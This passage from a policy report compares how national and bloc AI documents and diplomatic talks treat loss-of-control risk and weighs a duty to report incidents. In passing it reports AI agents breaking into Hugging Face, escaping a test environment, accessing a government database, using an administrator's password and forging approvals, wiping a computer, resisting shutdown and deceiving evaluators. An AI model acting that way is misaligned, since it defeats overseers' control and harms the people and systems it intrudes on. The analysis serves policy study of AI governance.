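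The April meeting connected AI with defence, but the code covers only civilian systems. Much of Russia's policy on military and intelligence uses is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the security services have strict instructions on keeping AI under control or none. Clause 2.9 also does not show whether an agency is already monitoring work on strong AI, and such monitoring would probably be secret.

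The next public evidence will probably come from the national strategy, which Luan reports Putin wants to update to cover the period to 2036. Its drafters already have a legal definition of strong AI, and they could add a duty to test for the kind of evasion Putin described. The rules for agents that he asked industry to propose may arrive sooner. They would address loss of control directly if they banned agents from changing their own permissions, but not if they only settled who pays for a mistaken contract.

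## Comparisons across documents, consultations and opinion surveys

In November 2026 Vladimir Putin described neural networks that try to get round prohibitions. Twelve weeks earlier, according to the official record from SCO (2026), he had attended the Bishkek summit, where leaders agreed a declaration about the use of AI against people or states. Russia looks worried about loss of control in the first text but unconcerned in the second. A comparison of many documents depends less on any single one, but researchers still have to choose the documents and interpret each passage.

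### Fourteen documents side by side

| Document | Year | Legal status | Hazard named | Cause | Remedy | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian code of ethics, clause 2.9 | 2021 | Voluntary code | Threats from self-improving or "strong" AI, not described | AI systems | Cooperation among developers; state control of use | Recognised, narrowly |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Political | Misuse; "issues of control" | Malicious users; AI systems | Testing and openness by developers | Recognised |
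| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | 2023 | One government's proposal | Hard-to-foresee risks; misuse | Partly left open | Human control; testing by level of risk | Translated |
| African Union strategy | 2024 | Non-binding | Bias, lost jobs, unequal access, foreign influence; "existential risks" | Mostly people, companies and states | Skills, data, oversight bodies, diplomacy | Absent or replaced; one phrase translated |
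| ASEAN expanded guide | 2025 | Voluntary | Errors, fraud, bias; AI beyond human constraint | Users; AI systems | Product testing; alignment research | Absent in the main list; recognised on frontier risks |
| Kigali declaration | 2025 | Political | Lack of computing power, money and skills | Markets and states | Investment; African infrastructure | Mostly replaced |
| BRICS statement on AI | 2025 | Political | AGI in few hands; an unstated threat to human authority | Companies and states; left open | Wider access; human supervision | Replaced; translated |
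| SCO Tianjin Declaration | 2025 | Political | Unequal access | Left open | Joint development | Mostly replaced |
| WAICO agreement | 2026 | Treaty awaiting ratifications | Unequal access; unspecified risks | Left open | Training, supply of technology, coordinated standards | Replaced; absent on loss of control |
| Chinese Chair's Statement, points 7 to 9 | 2026 | Host's statement | Misuse; threats to infrastructure; misbehaving agents, by implication | Partly AI systems | Guardrails, boundaries, tracing, alerts | Translated |
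| Russian AI law | 2026 | Binding | Technological dependence | Foreign suppliers and governments | Domestic models | Replaced |
| SCO Bishkek Declaration | 2026 | Political | AI used against people and states | Hostile states and groups | Cooperation on AI and information security | Absent or replaced |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration | 2026 | Political | None specific | None given | Growth and access | Absent, provisionally |
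| Chinese AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 2026 | Voluntary | Models that resist shutdown and deceive evaluators | AI systems | Technical controls at each stage; outside verification | Recognised |

Four of the fourteen documents recognise the hazard in at least one passage, and none of the four is legally binding. The Russian law and the WAICO treaty are the only texts written to have legal force, and both are mainly about access to technology or dependence on it.

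Whether a document recognises loss-of-control and alignment risks seems to depend more on who wrote it than on which region it comes from. An association of technology companies maintains the Russian code, a technical committee wrote the Chinese framework, and ASEAN's guide is long enough to devote a page to frontier risks. Heads of state agreed the BRICS and SCO texts, none of which counts as recognising the risks. The Bletchley Declaration is the exception, but it came from a summit that the British government had called specifically to discuss frontier AI.

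The selection is deliberate and small, so four out of fourteen is not an estimate of how often governments write about loss of control.

### Two hard classifications

Clause 2.9 of the Russian code only just counts as "recognised", because its heading mentions recursive self-improvement but the clause never describes a threat. A stricter reader could classify it as "translated", arguing that "threats" might mean mass unemployment or a rival country getting strong AI first, and that a government worried about either would also want state control.

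Point 9 of the Chinese Chair's Statement has the opposite problem. Its remedies would suit runaway agents, but it never names that hazard, so it counts as "translated". A reader who gave more weight to remedies could choose "recognised" instead, arguing that people demand behavioural boundaries only for machines that might cross them.

If both readings changed, the total would still be four, but no Russian document would count as recognised, and China's international position would look much closer to its domestic guidance. Two people coding the passages separately might well disagree on both readings. Published studies address this by using several coders and reporting how often they agree.

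### Published content analyses

Researchers have compared AI policy documents on a much larger scale, though often without the organisations this report covers. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) analyses 13 supranational texts, eight from EU bodies and the rest from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. BRICS, the African Union and ASEAN had published substantial AI texts before the study's cut-off in August 2025, but the sample includes none of them.

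Faveri and Bhasin (2026) made a broader comparison in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched for AI strategies from 205 countries, found that 95 had one, and analysed 74 national strategies and three regional ones, including the African Union's. They read the strategies to list recurring themes, then reread them all, marking each theme as present or absent and recording the supporting text.

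| Theme | National strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Loss of control is not among the patterns the study reports. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that no strategy mentions it. The list covers recurring themes, so it could have missed a subject that only two or three governments raise. The study also excluded strategies not written in English, which matters a good deal for a comparison involving China and Russia. A strategy that mentions ethics in one sentence gets the same mark as one that sets up a regulator.

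Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies match their regional strategy more closely than national strategies in the EU or the Nordic-Baltic region match theirs. Only two goals in the African national texts were missing from the African Union's strategy. The African Union's strategy is therefore a fair guide to African governments' own plans, at least those in English.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026) study Africa more closely in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. They read every document in full, having judged the collection too small and varied for computational methods such as topic modelling. Translation problems kept some material out.

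Iluobe and Selvan coded all fourteen strategies and frameworks as putting a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more, with Nigeria and Morocco scoring high and six countries, including Egypt and Senegal, scoring low. A high safety score is weak evidence of attention to loss of control, because Iluobe and Selvan counted ethics, governance and risk management together. They found that most safety passages concern disinformation, privacy, bias, cyberattacks and jobs.

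They call longer-term dangers "structural" and found little sustained discussion of them. This category includes both AI that pursues goals at odds with human welfare and the concentration of power in a few companies. Under the four readings used above, a passage about AI pursuing such goals would count as recognised, and one about corporate power as replaced. A government could therefore improve its structural score by criticising the power of large AI companies, without discussing loss of control.

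Iluobe and Selvan also consider the argument that safety is a luxury poorer countries can leave for later. They partly accept it, but reply that many of the harms are already happening and that technology companies help decide which subjects governments treat as urgent. The first reply is stronger for deepfakes than for loss of control. For loss of control, the better reply is that Africa is exposed to systems built elsewhere.

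*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, in which one person scored 21 governance instruments against 29 kinds of risk, reports quite different results. The scale runs from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement, and the average score was 0.64. "Alignment and control" had the highest average of the eight risk groups (1.04) and economic risks had the lowest (0.30), the reverse of what someone who had read only the national strategies would expect.

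The choice of documents explains much of the contrast. The author picked instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI and included the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which exist largely to deal with dangerous capabilities. National strategies are mostly plans for growth. An economic goal is also different from an economic risk, so a government can devote forty pages to becoming an AI leader without making any provision for workers who lose their jobs.

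Language models can classify far more documents than people can, but they also make mistakes. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. The results placed "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same documents, warns that the model did not understand this category well enough for the result to be usable. MIT also cautions that the collection is mainly American and that the model tended to credit a document with covering a risk whenever it contained governance language. A BRICS promise of human oversight and accountability contains the kind of language that would lead to this error.

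### Why word counts go wrong

Counting words takes less work than either method but is even less reliable. A search for "control" would find the African Union communiqué on Africa's need to control its AI technology and the draft UN code in which several SCO members defended a state's "right to independent control", though neither is about an AI system that escapes its operators.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson's answer to a UN consultation shows even more clearly how counting keywords can mislead. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asks the UN to put "human accountability for and control of AI" first, and two sentences later asks for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". A program counting "control" and "existential" would wrongly score her as deeply worried about that threat.

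The meaning of "safety" varies just as much. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, said in the same consultation that a group of themes called "AI Safety" should include human rights. That grouping is reasonable for organising a meeting, but under it a discussion of discrimination would count as a discussion of safety.

Searches also miss relevant passages. A search for "loss of control" would find nothing in the Bletchley Declaration, the benchmark text, which uses "issues of control" instead. The phrase does appear in the English version of China's 2024 framework, but not in its scenario of AI seizing power. Adding synonyms to the search would catch more of these passages but also produce more false hits. Someone has to read the sentences around each hit to find out what the danger is and what causes it.

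### An index from Fudan University

Fudan University in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Index at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In *World AI Conference*, a report for the broadcaster CGTN, Wu (2026) describes the index as evaluating international AI governance from the perspective of the Global South. A Fudan vice-president told Wu that the university's reports present the views of China and the Global South, along with solutions.

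Wu does not give the indicators, so it is unclear whether the index measures anything related to loss of control. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a companion report from the same Fudan centre, suggests the centre's priorities. It lists four things that will decide whether AI serves shared development: a fair part in governance, affordable technology, local applications, and a foundation for safety. An index built on that list could give a good score to a country with affordable models and a role in international governance, even if nobody there could stop a misbehaving AI agent. The list also closely matches China's foreign policy, which is a reason to check the index's weights before using its scores.

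### The summits after Bletchley, and other Western texts

In a paper from a Chinese university, Yao et al. argue that Western governments have played down AI safety in their international work. They cite the Paris and New Delhi summits, the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, and the renaming of the British and American safety institutes. If they are right, economic framing is not peculiar to BRICS or the African Union.

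The emphasis of the AI summits changed between 2023 and 2025. Before Bletchley in 2023, officials wanted action that "promotes safety at the frontier of AI", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*. At Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, but ministers also went further than Bletchley on loss of control, issuing a statement that mentions models that might evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates were among its supporters, but China was not. At Paris in February 2025, the emphasis moved to investment and opportunity.

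The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a New Delhi Declaration unrelated to the one BRICS adopted that September. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations supported it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* breaks this down into 86 countries and two organisations. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports more than 90 supporters, perhaps because some joined late. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the EU among them.

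The declaration has seven pillars, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems. Its security passage, as quoted by Daily Sabah, describes secure and trusted AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The passage presents safety as a condition for getting people to use AI. Judged on that passage alone, the declaration counts as "absent" on loss of control. Its pillars on access and growth resemble passages that count as "replaced" in BRICS texts.

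The G7 leaders who met at Évian in June 2026 adopted nine declarations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, describes the main AI commitments as concerning children, with provisions for age-appropriate chatbots and action against AI-generated abuse material. The leaders' other AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Sharing this information could help with escaped AI agents if governments agree to count an escape as an incident. The heads of several leading AI companies joined the leaders for lunch, so expertise was available at the summit.

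Later that month the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington. Tanner and colleagues describe the statement as a commitment to a pro-growth approach to AI. It came out of a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica there and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, which suggests that at least one government treats American and Chinese offers of technology as compatible.

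Economic framing is not specific to non-Western bodies. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) finds economic competitiveness and scientific leadership at the centre of AI strategies worldwide. The economic concerns differ by region. American texts focus on staying ahead and securing supply, while African and BRICS texts focus more often on catching up and avoiding dependence. Texts from both groups usually do not discuss AI escaping human control.

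Western institutions still work on the problem, which weakens Yao et al.'s claim if it means that the West has stopped. The EU's code of practice still covers loss of control, and the renamed British institute was testing a Chinese model in 2026 when the model got out of its test environment. The US government's centre for AI standards has agreements to evaluate models from five developers before release. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this centre concentrates on weapons and cyber risks, whereas South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate. The US, which has the most frontier developers, is thus less explicit about the hazard than its ally South Korea, which has far fewer.

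China follows a similar pattern, with vague texts abroad and detailed ones at home. A summit declaration is a poor guide to domestic work in either case. The comparison is less reassuring for BRICS, the SCO and the African Union, because many of their members have no testing institute to make up for a vague declaration.

### Before and after the break-in at Hugging Face

The intrusion by OpenAI's agents became public in July 2026. SCO and BRICS leaders met within two months, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

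The SCO's earlier texts date from Tianjin in 2025. They include a main declaration and a separate statement on AI, which supported the UN's central role and welcomed General Assembly resolutions on capacity-building and sustainable development, according to GMT8 Press' *Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2025). At Bishkek, on 31 August and 1 September 2026, the leaders adopted 28 documents. CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* lists a memorandum on AI, a plan on information security for 2026 to 2028, and a concept for regional data centres and computing capacity. law.by's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* also lists the data centre concept. Neither account mentions agents escaping control, and the known wording of the Bishkek Declaration is about the use of AI as a weapon. Both accounts are summaries, so one of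 the 28 documents could still mention loss of control, most likely the information security plan.

The earlier BRICS text is the foreign ministers' outcome document of May 2026. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* highlights growth and access to AI resources in that document. The published abridgement of the leaders' declaration of 12 September has much the same content and does not mention agents.

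On this evidence, the break-in did not visibly change what either group was willing to say jointly. Their governments may still have cared, but diplomats settle much of a declaration weeks before the summit. Some may also have seen the episode as an American company's failure, or as an ordinary cyberattack that their existing texts already covered.

Lack of time is only a partial explanation. On 13 September Ramaphosa raised the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, and a day later the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its account of models breaking out of isolation. Two months was long enough for a president's speechwriters and a national committee to address the issue, but BRICS and the SCO also needed agreement among ten or more governments, which probably caused most of the delay.

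Even if the September texts had mentioned agents, their timing would have been weak evidence that the Hugging Face news was the reason. TC260 was already describing AI that seizes control from people in 2024, and others' interest could also predate the news. The 2026 G7 and AI Opportunity texts don't provide a useful comparison because both date from June, before the news broke. The next SCO and BRICS summits will be a fairer test because their drafters will have had about a year to consider it. Pakistan chairs the SCO until its next summit, and China will host the BRICS summit.

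### What 1,500 submissions to the UN show

Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers asked governments, companies, civil society and researchers what it should cover. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

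This is the best available evidence that diplomatic texts reflect the priorities of governments in particular, but it is limited by the organisers' question. Respondents could choose up to four priorities from seven themes, according to a copy of the form in the OECD's submission (2026). A government could therefore choose both capacity-building and safety, so the fact that one theme came first does not mean that governments rejected the other. The ITU release does not give the number of governments that answered or the size of the gap.

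Loss of control was also not on the list. The relevant option was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which both a bank worried about fraud and a researcher worried about misalignment could choose. Someone who feared losing control of AI might equally have chosen "transparency, accountability, and human oversight", a separate option that also ranked high. The result therefore measures interest in safety in a very broad sense.

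The origin of the submissions makes it less likely that the split is between a wealthy North worried about safety and a poorer South worried about access. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Safety would be unlikely to come first in most non-government groups without considerable support from those two continents, although a breakdown by both region and group would be needed to confirm this.

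Aneja and Gupta, of the Digital Futures Lab, also object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good. They point out that the Geneva sessions on opportunities and capacity came before those on safety and human rights, and ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. Their criticism of development framing is not based on fears of runaway AI.

Most groups gave priority to safety, but that priority is hard to find in the outcome. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports four areas of emerging agreement from the co-chairs' summary: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights with special attention to children, and international cooperation. The first area mentions risks as something to weigh against opportunities. Civil society groups had a wide agenda afterwards. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on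 inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* covers data governance, manipulative design and children's education, and also calls for capacity-building.

### Whether silence reflects public indifference

If people in these countries did not care about losing control of AI, that would be enough to explain their governments' silence on it. A proper test would require polling the general public, but the nearest cross-country evidence comes from experts, journalists and people who chose to respond to an official request.

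TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey of 272 AI experts in 37 countries, who judged that 18 of 24 categories of risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe on current trends. That total does not show how they rated loss of control by itself, or whether experts in Africa and Southeast Asia agreed with those in the United States. AI experts' views are also a poor guide to public opinion.

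*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines news coverage from 27 countries in Asia, Africa, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania, and identifies six broad types of AI risk, including existential risk. It treats coverage as an influence on public opinion, not a measure of it, so the findings do not show whether readers are worried about existential risk.

When the UN Development Programme (UNDP) asked for submissions about AI safety, respondents raised more practical concerns. UNDP lists fraud and deepfakes as leading concerns in Latin America, disinformation in the Arab states, and fairness and poorly supported languages in Europe and Central Asia. The main concerns from North America were misinformation, the origin of data, deepfakes and bias. Loss of control does not appear there either, so its omission is not limited to the Global South.

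Some leaders are clearly aware of the danger but rank it below another concern. Iluobe and Selvan open their study with a line from Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Voters might agree with him or be more afraid of AI than he is. A useful poll would ask separately about losing control of AI, losing a job to it and being cheated by someone using it, in the languages people speak at home. It would also ask people to rank the three, because almost anyone will say yes when asked whether a danger is worrying.

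## What the wording means for international coordination

On 12 September 2026, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates adopted the BRICS New Delhi Declaration, whose published abridgement does not mention loss of control. Nine days later, leaders of both countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement published by Finland's president. The signatories warn that capable AI systems have been "circumventing testing safeguards" and entering real-world systems without authorisation, and they call for mandatory testing before deployment. The passage counts as "recognised" because it attributes the hazard to the AI systems and proposes a remedy that targets them.

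Kazakhstan's president signed too, about three weeks after the SCO summit in Bishkek. A government can evidently say nothing about loss of control in one group and describe it plainly in another. The implications for an international agreement depend on why the language was missing.

### Four explanations for missing or altered language

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Remedy it implies |
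|---|---|---|
| Consensus bargaining | Drafts in which a phrase on loss of control appears and then disappears; members that sign stronger texts elsewhere | Smaller coalitions that others can join later; wording that members have already accepted |
| Few frontier developers or technical staff | Governments that start naming the risk after they set up a testing institute | Training, and access to models for testing |
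| A considered priority for development | Records of officials who discussed the risk and ranked it below electricity, schools or jobs | Agreements that serve both aims |
| Suspicion that safety rules protect Western advantage | Objections to limits on who may have AI, but not to tests of the richest developers | Rules that apply to the leading developers first; evaluators from many countries |

More than one of these can be true of the same government, and most of the drafting records that would help tell them apart are not public.

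The September call is good evidence for consensus bargaining. South Africa and the Emirates probably did not change their minds about AI in nine days, but they were negotiating with different partners. The call does not show that either asked BRICS to include a sentence on loss of control and was refused. Most members of the four groups have not signed the call, though it remains open to them, so bargaining may explain the silence of a few governments better than that of the rest.

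A shortage of specialists fits the regional texts better. Singapore and Kenya both belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, and both signed the call. But South Africa has no frontier developer, and its president has spoken about the problem more plainly than most. Unfamiliarity with AI is no longer a plausible explanation either. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Still, writing a rule on agents' permissions requires someone who has tested agents, whereas mentioning AI in a speech does not.

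Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the UN's 2026 consultation, which suggests that development is a real priority for them. It is harder to say whether they weighed it against loss of control, because few documents record officials doing so. A government can pursue both aims. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that she also described participants' support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

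Suspicion of Western motives is most visible in Russia. In September, Russia's deputy representative told the UN Security Council that reducing AI's risks requires human control first of all, but that each state should decide on its own controls, Xinhua reports. He wanted any dialogue to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. A government that fears Western rule-making would take this position, but so would one that wants to avoid any outside limits. Offering Russia a UN rule that applied first to American laboratories would be a better test of its motive.

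Bargaining probably explains most about BRICS, and staffing helps explain why ASEAN's guide is more detailed than the African Union's strategy. The SCO's older security doctrine explains its texts better than either bargaining or staffing does.

### Signatures, votes and joint tests

Finland's list has leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are on the list and had also signed the WAICO agreement that summer, so joining China's organisation did not stop them from signing a text on controlling frontier models. The United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil are not on the list.

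In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on capacity-building, both without a vote. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote. But in February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

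China and Russia supported a body that studies loss of control, among other subjects, while the United States, which has the most frontier developers, opposed it. The declarations alone might have suggested the opposite. However, voting for a list of scientists does not commit a government to their conclusions. Russia's record is also mixed, since in December 2024 it and North Korea cast the only votes against a resolution on military AI.

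Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, explained the US position at the New Delhi AI summit later that February: "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to The Korea Times' *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). The United States still supported the summit's general declaration, so it seems to object more to international institutions than to joint statements. In September, Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports.

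Joint testing is better evidence of conduct than a signature, because it takes staff, money and some willingness to share results. Kenya and Singapore took part alongside richer countries in a 2025 exercise on AI agents run by the network of safety institutes. No member of BRICS or the SCO was among the network's founders. Tanner and colleagues report that the Chinese research institute CAICT launched a separate initiative in July 2026 to pool methods for evaluating foundation models. The network and CAICT could compare results on the same model without merging their efforts, which would show whether they define a failed test the same way.

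### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

BRICS leaders, the SCO's statement on AI and the WAICO agreement all give the United Nations a central role. The blocs could therefore discuss loss of control most easily in the two new UN bodies, because their governments would not first have to accept a Western forum.

The Global Dialogue is a meeting for all 193 UN member states, together with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that its present mandate covers only the New York session, while the scientific panel has a three-year term. The resolution that created the two bodies limits them to non-military AI.

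In the preliminary report it presented in Geneva, the panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of controlling agents are not keeping up. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. In September the panel published the brief on misaligned agents that describes the break-in at Hugging Face.

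The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel easier for rival governments to support, but it also lets them welcome the report without acting on it. A diplomat who wants a rule on AI agents can cite the panel's evidence of the problem but has to look elsewhere for a proposed rule.

The Security Council has more authority, and on 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast systems to report and classify incidents. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council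 meeting* (Zhang, 2026) said both companies were expected to speak, but Xinhua names only Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face as invited speakers. An account from Moonshot of Kimi K3's escape would have been useful.

### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks stalled, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that delegations should include both senior officials and technical experts. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

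The nuclear understanding is narrow, but it is much more definite than "human control" in a BRICS text because it specifies that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has offered a way to verify it, and it was probably easy to accept because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

Contacts between the US and China resumed in 2026 under Donald Trump. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren travelled to China in the spring as private researchers to make the American case about loss of control, as they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). Two weeks later, at a summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). Officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, China Daily reports in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*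 (2026).

After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. A reader who took the American term in its usual sense would think the channel covered only systems far beyond human ability.

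Neither statement defines an incident. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover rapid warnings, pre-deployment model assessments and human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

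Specialists disagree about how much coordination to attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls and access to American models. The Center for American Progress (2026) wants the two sides to explicitly discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that the work will take at least one or two years, starting with cyber and biological misuse and possibly extending to loss of control.

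Starting with misuse makes diplomatic sense because the Chinese and US governments already worry about it, but loss of control could stay at the bottom of the agenda, as it does in many of the blocs' texts. China could help by saying what it wants from the dialogue. Tsinghua CISS criticizes what is apparently Beijing's failure to set out a clear public agenda, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed items.

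### What the scientists' dialogues have agreed

Scientists from China and the West have already agreed on much more specific language through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought together senior researchers from both since 2023. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from an IDAIS meeting in Venice, warns that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

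They propose three processes. Under emergency preparedness agreements, national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents, set "tripwires" and make contingency plans. Under a safety assurance framework, developers of a model whose capabilities exceed a set threshold would have to present a high-confidence case that it is safe before deploying it. Third, governments and philanthropists would fund independent verification research so that one state could check another's claims.

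The statement shows that Chinese and Western experts can describe the hazard in the same words, despite differences in language and culture. It is weaker evidence about governments, because the participants did not have to protect a national industry or make concessions on the wording in return for something else. The participants have still done some of the drafting that an eventual agreement would need.

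### Whether different framings prevent agreement

Different understandings of "AI risk" do not necessarily prevent governments from coordinating, because states often support the same measure for different reasons. The United States and China announced a single incident channel in the same week that their representatives took opposite positions on global governance at the Security Council. However, a common rule on "AI risk" would bind governments to different things if one means an escaped agent, another means foreign control of its data centres, and a third means a shortage of chips.

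That reply works for the decision to create a channel, but not for the channel's details. Officials have to decide which events trigger a warning, and those who picture only foreign attackers will choose different events from those who picture misbehaving AI agents. Different framings therefore seem more likely to leave an agreement without a usable definition of those events than to prevent an agreement.

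The idea of "human control" supports a more hopeful view, because few other ideas about AI safety are so widely accepted. BRICS leaders promise human authority, China has used "human control" since 2023, Russia endorsed the idea at the Security Council, and the signatories of the September call want AI under "human direction, oversight and control". The objection is that governments accept the idea because it requires nothing of them. António Guterres addressed this problem in New Delhi when he said that the goal was "to make human control a technical reality — not a slogan".

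The nuclear understanding suggests doing this by attaching the phrase to a particular decision. Governments could agree, for instance, that an AI agent must never approve an increase in its own permissions, a rule that testers can check. If delegates refuse every such application of a phrase they have already endorsed, their refusal will at least show that the endorsement meant little.

Others would ignore the blocs and concentrate on the United States and China as the countries that matter most. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from the UN panel that support this approach. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. If both governments required their laboratories to run a shutdown test, most frontier models would undergo it, whatever ASEAN or the African Union wrote.

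The best reply is that the damage does not stay in the United States and China. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Australia could not have prevented this by regulating its own developers, but it needed to know what had happened, and other governments needed to know whether to look for the same thing. Preventing such incidents therefore requires the United States and China, but detecting and containing them may depend on almost any country.

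### An international duty to report loss-of-control incidents

Reporting is a useful test case because it would be less demanding for governments than a limit on training. Under one possible rule, a developer or operator would have to tell its national authority within three days of discovering that an AI system had exceeded its permissions and had also resisted a shutdown, concealed its actions or entered someone else's systems. The authority would then warn every affected state and send a short summary to the others.

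The intrusion at Hugging Face would clearly qualify, and so would the case of the customs agent that used an administrator's password and forged staff approval, though the three days would begin only when an official noticed. The case of the Tsinghua student's agent, which wiped a work computer instead of using the sandbox, probably would not qualify, because the agent neither hid anything nor entered another party's systems. States might want a voluntary route for near misses like this one.

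Existing texts already contain some of what such a duty requires, along with several phrases that a reluctant government could use against it.

| Existing wording or proposal | Source | Effect on a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| "Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | September 2026 call | Supports it directly |
| Compulsory incident reports | Ramaphosa, 2026 | Supports it directly, but for one BRICS member only |
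| Staff report to regulators, users and suppliers according to severity | ASEAN expanded guide | Supplies a sequence for national reports |
| Public registers that include incidents | African Union strategy | Supplies a place to collect them |
| Tracing and alerts for agents | Chinese Chair's Statement | Helps operators notice that something has happened |
| "National policies and security considerations" | BRICS statement, 2025 | Lets each government decide what to withhold |
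| Civilian AI only | BRICS statement; WAICO agreement | Leaves out military laboratories |
| Controls decided by each state | Russia at the Security Council | Works against a common definition |
| AI used against sovereignty and territorial integrity | SCO Bishkek Declaration | Encourages the victim to look for a hostile state |

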